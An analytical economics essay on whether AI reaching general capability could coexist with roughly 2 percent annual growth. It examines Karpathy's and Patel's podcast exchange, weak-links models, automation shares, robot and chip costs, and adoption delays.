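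The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Karpathy avoids the conflict by never fully accepting the first two claims. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he argues that Karpathy must accept either that AI feeds back into its own progress, in which case growth should rise, or that AI is an ordinary technology, in which case the word "explosion" is misleading. Mowshowitz complains that Karpathy treats 2 percent growth "like it's some law of nature" and in places denies the premise of AGI.

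This point has some merit. Karpathy uses the broad definition of AGI and criticizes people who leave out physical work. But when Patel asks what such a system would do to growth, Karpathy predicts that AI will fail at some tasks. That prediction is reasonable, but it describes a world without AGI as he defines it.

The meaning of "explosion" also changes. At 2 percent growth, income doubles every 35 years. In an explosion, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first took 35 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 years (35 + 17.5 + 8.75 + ...), and income would become infinite.

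Karpathy says that growth will stay on the same exponential and that this exponential will become "extremely vertical". He may mean only that its slope will keep rising, since an exponential never becomes vertical. GDP per person is about $94,000 today, so 2 percent growth adds about $1,900 in a year. After a century of such growth, income would be about $680,000, and 2 percent growth would add about $13,600 in a year. Life could therefore change much faster in absolute terms even if the growth rate stayed the same.

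"Self-improvement" can mean that engineers use existing software to write new software, which they have done since the first compilers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter definition, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable. The looser kind of self-improvement has coexisted with 2 percent growth for decades, but this is weak evidence about the stricter kind, which would remove the need for human researchers.

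Karpathy's forecast is consistent but fairly ordinary if all the key terms have their looser meanings, because it then amounts to automation and growth both continuing. If they have their stricter meanings, the forecast can hold only if something stops very capable machines from raising growth.

### If AI does only digital work

Karpathy himself guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is pure knowledge work, the kind someone could do from home. If AI became infinitely productive at this work and no better at anything else, the weak-links formula would give a limited, one-time gain. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

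| Share of the economy that AI automates | One-time gain in output | Extra growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 0.5 points |
| 15 percent | 7 percent | 0.7 points |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 1.0 point |
| 33 percent | 19 percent | 1.7 points |
| 50 percent | 35 percent | 3.0 points |

At 15 percent, the middle of Karpathy's range, output rises by only about 7 percent. Spread over ten years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in growth, and it might only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Karpathy's forecast is therefore coherent if AGI is defined as covering only digital work. An AI system could be far better than any person at mathematics, programming and law, and could keep improving itself, while growth stayed near 2 percent.

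It is less secure if his guess about knowledge work's share of the economy is too low. Jones and Tonetti assume a share of one third of GDP. Mowshowitz estimates that knowledge work makes up about 75 percent of economic value. He asked an AI model what share of work is knowledge work, then assumed that such work is worth twice as much as other work. If he means 75 percent of the value of labor, and workers receive about two thirds of GDP, then knowledge work is half of GDP and growth would be about 5 percent a year for a decade. Growth also depends on σ. Windows on Theory uses a formula equivalent to a σ of 0.5 and finds that automating 30 percent of the economy could raise GDP by about 42 percent, or 3.5 percent a year over ten years.

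If former knowledge workers moved into the remaining jobs, the gain would also rise, from 7 percent to as much as 23 percent, or 2 percentage points a year over a decade. For Karpathy's forecast to hold, the transition would then have to take at least twenty years, or workers would have to be slow to retrain, both of which are plausible.

Research is harder to reconcile with 2 percent growth because it is partly knowledge work. By Jones's estimates, if AI made research effort in every field grow 10 percent a year instead of 4, the long-run growth of ideas would rise from about 1.3 to 3.3 percent. Economic growth would stay near 2 percent only if laboratories, clinical trials and other physical steps held back most of this extra research. The podcast Justified Posteriors discusses a model with a similar constraint. The model's economy has an intelligence sector and a physical sector, and output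 levels off even if AI grows without limit.

The arrangement lasts until machines can also do physical work at a reasonable cost. Karpathy expects that to happen "some amount of time later", so the digital case is temporary even in his view.

### If a few tasks resist

Machines might learn to do most physical work but still fail at some of it. As long as people have to do an essential part of production, output has a ceiling, but it can grow fast before it gets there. If σ is 0.3, the tasks that need people account for 20 percent of all costs, and machines do the rest almost for free, output doubles. That doubling adds less than one percentage point to annual growth only if it takes at least 70 years.

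AI must therefore take over the remaining tasks slowly. Karpathy's experience at Tesla gave him a reason to expect this. A demonstration may work 90 percent of the time, but a product may need 99.999 percent, and he says each additional nine takes about as much effort as the last. A CMU truck drove itself in 1986, and Karpathy took a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, yet he still doesn't consider self-driving finished.

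This is a good explanation for a delay, but not for a very long one. Karpathy says his team gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years. At that pace, going from 90 to 99.999 percent would take roughly seven to ten years. Growth could stay near 2 percent for decades only if many tasks were much harder than driving, or if machines learned to do different kinds of work one after another instead of all at once.

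Even self-driving cars may be spreading faster than they seem to be. According to Mowshowitz, Waymo provided about 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. He put the total for all ride services in the United States at about 100 million a week, so Waymo was still too small to affect GDP. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 100 million rides a week in less than five years. Cities, regulators and the cost of cars could easily slow it down before then, but a technology can spread quickly while it is still too small to show up in GDP.

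*Windows on Theory* makes the same point about automation in general. If the share of tasks that machines can't do halves every six months, machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing 97 percent in two years. The blog calls this rate extremely aggressive, since it ignores how long firms take to adopt a technology. If machines instead take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the same change takes about 29 years. The remaining share shrinks along a smooth exponential in both cases, so Karpathy's belief in gradual change does not by itself imply slow growth.

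### If something else holds growth down

Energy shortages, laws and a preference for human work could keep growth low even if machines could do everything. But a limit that holds growth at 2 percent has to tighten as machines improve. If the economy's potential output grew 10 percent a year while regulation kept actual growth at 2 percent, after 30 years the economy would produce only about a tenth of what it could. Cunningham (2026) makes a similar argument about regulation in *Taking AGI Literally*. The more output the rules prevent, the more people gain by evading them or moving elsewhere.

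Such a limit could last for years, but that wouldn't explain why growth would settle at 2 percent. A fixed supply of power or chips would eventually push growth toward zero, while a supply that grew 8 percent a year might allow growth of around 8 percent.

GDP could also miss the gains, in principle indefinitely, if people kept moving their spending to new products whose supply grew slowly. Karpathy instead argues that the iPhone is hard to find in GDP because it spread slowly, not because statisticians failed to count its benefits.

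His answer about the internet is closer to the idea that AI could offset a slowdown. That idea could work for a steadily improving technology, but it fits an explosion poorly. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point to growth today and its contribution doubles every five years. In about nine years it would add 1.7 points, enough to replace all the growth that Jones expects to fade. Five years later it would add 3.4 points, and with no further decline to offset, total growth would be 3.7 percent. After another five years, total growth would be about 7 percent.

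### Where the combination fails

Each of these explanations depends on something staying scarce or being left out of GDP. An intelligence explosion is no longer compatible with 2 percent growth once machines can do the last essential tasks, including physical ones, more cheaply than people, and companies can invest in building more of those machines. People may still do some inessential work then, as Restrepo allows, but a shortage of their labor can no longer explain slow growth.

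Growth could still be 2 percent a year. In the earlier example, total output grew at that rate when a machine that did $100,000 of work a year cost $91,000. But the machines would be unlikely to stay the same in an intelligence explosion. If their price fell 10 percent a year and nothing else changed, annual growth would be about 4 percent after one year, 10 percent after three and 17 percent after five.

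To hold growth at 2 percent through those five years, people would have to cut their saving from 20 to about 12 percent of income, then keep cutting it at exactly the rate machines got cheaper. The example gives them no reason to do that. A falling price for the machines' work would also slow growth, but it would slow it to 2 percent only by coincidence. *Windows on Theory* calls a related case, in which job losses exactly cancel the gains from higher productivity, a "knife edge", and expresses doubt that such a balance could last while AI kept getting better and cheaper.

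Karpathy gives no reason for such a brake. He relies on the historical record, but all of it comes from economies that couldn't run without people.

This doesn't settle when, if ever, the combination will fail. Cunningham lists Karpathy among people who seem to believe that AGI would not transform the economy, but wonders how much of the disagreement is about what AGI means. A reader of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a post by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, suggests that economists mostly doubt that superintelligence will arrive within about a decade. An economist with that doubt can consistently forecast 2 percent growth for the next ten years and still agree that growth would not stay at 2 percent if machines could do all work cheaply.

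### What forecasts of fast growth assume

The argument that capable machines would cause an economic boom also depends on further assumptions. The machines have to be cheap, and they have to replace people quickly, and completely enough to remove the bottlenecks.

Cunningham imagines 100 million AI workers, roughly the number of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 that he thinks are likely to exist in 2030. He assumes their number doubles every year. His draft says doubling labor would raise GDP by a third, but with the labor share he uses, two thirds, the rise would be 59 percent, which should strengthen his conclusion. He also expects capital and technology to grow faster, until output roughly doubles every year.

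He assumes from the start that each chip can do a person's job. He defines AGI to include physical tasks but leaves robots out of the calculation. At about $30,000 per chip, the first doubling would cost $3 trillion and the fourth $24 trillion, which is three quarters of today's US GDP. For the doublings to continue, chip prices would have to fall quickly or output would already have to be growing very fast.

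Cunningham answers the weak-links argument by saying that if any bottleneck remains, AGI has not arrived. That follows from his definition of AGI, which doesn't mention cost. A robot that can rewire an old house for $50,000 would meet the definition, but electricians who charge less would still have work.

Patel sometimes defines AGI too narrowly to support his conclusion. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel 2025) describes it as, for example, the ability to completely automate 95 percent of knowledge work jobs. If knowledge work is a third of the economy and σ is 0.3, that would produce a one-time increase in output of about 18 percent. AI would have to do much more than replace office workers to produce the growth of 20 percent a year that he mentioned to Karpathy. Ten years at that rate would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress, according to the debate between Clancy and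 Besiroglu.

Patel thinks robots mainly lack a mind that learns as people do, because people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with little training. If he is right, progress on learning would carry over to physical work in factories and homes. Companies would still have to build the robots and make them cheap and durable.

He also admits that current AI doesn't learn this way. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a person's job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. Training a system for each one costs more than it is worth, and people are valuable because they learn these tasks as they work.

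On this evidence, the immigrant comparison doesn't apply to today's AI, which is consistent with Patel's view. He thinks companies would adopt truly humanlike AI very quickly, because it could read all of a firm's documents in minutes and the firm could copy an AI worker it already trusted. He therefore calls blaming slow adoption "cope", an excuse for systems that aren't good enough yet. He quotes a post by Byrnes, who argues that AGI will be able to join the economy at once, as experienced immigrants do.

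The comparison is strongest for remote work, where a new employee needs only a computer and access to the firm's files. It is weaker where something other than the worker's ability is the obstacle. Many immigrant doctors, for example, can't practice until they get a local license. An AI system might also be unable to sign contracts or be held liable, and it can't do physical work until someone manufactures a body for it.

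Patel uses AI companies' revenue to measure how much ability AI still lacks. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and he put the companies' revenue at about 0.01 percent of that. OpenAI and Anthropic now take in about $135 billion a year between them, which is closer to 0.5 percent of $30 trillion in wages. The gap is closing fast but remains large. However, it overstates what AI can't do, because competition can keep the price of AI far below the wages of the people it replaces.

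Even with slow adoption, growth would not stay near 2 percent for long if AI raised potential output fast enough. Cunningham supposes that the economy closes only about 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, so half of any gap would remain after 20 years. If potential output doubles every year, the gap becomes so large that actual growth passes 20 percent in the third year and 50 percent in the fifth.

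The same delay matters much more when potential output grows more slowly. If potential output grows 20 percent a year, actual growth is about 2 percent in the third year, 4 percent in the fifth and 11 percent in the tenth. Whether potential output doubles every year depends on the cost and number of the machines, so supporters of fast growth can't assume that it will.

Karpathy and Patel are closer on the near future than their exchange suggests. In October 2025, both thought existing AI lacked important abilities. Karpathy expected AGI in about ten years, and Patel expects it within a decade or two. Patel adds that models become more impressive at the pace optimists predict, but more useful at the slower pace skeptics predict. They disagree mainly about what happens after that, once machines can learn any job and companies can make as many of them as they can afford.
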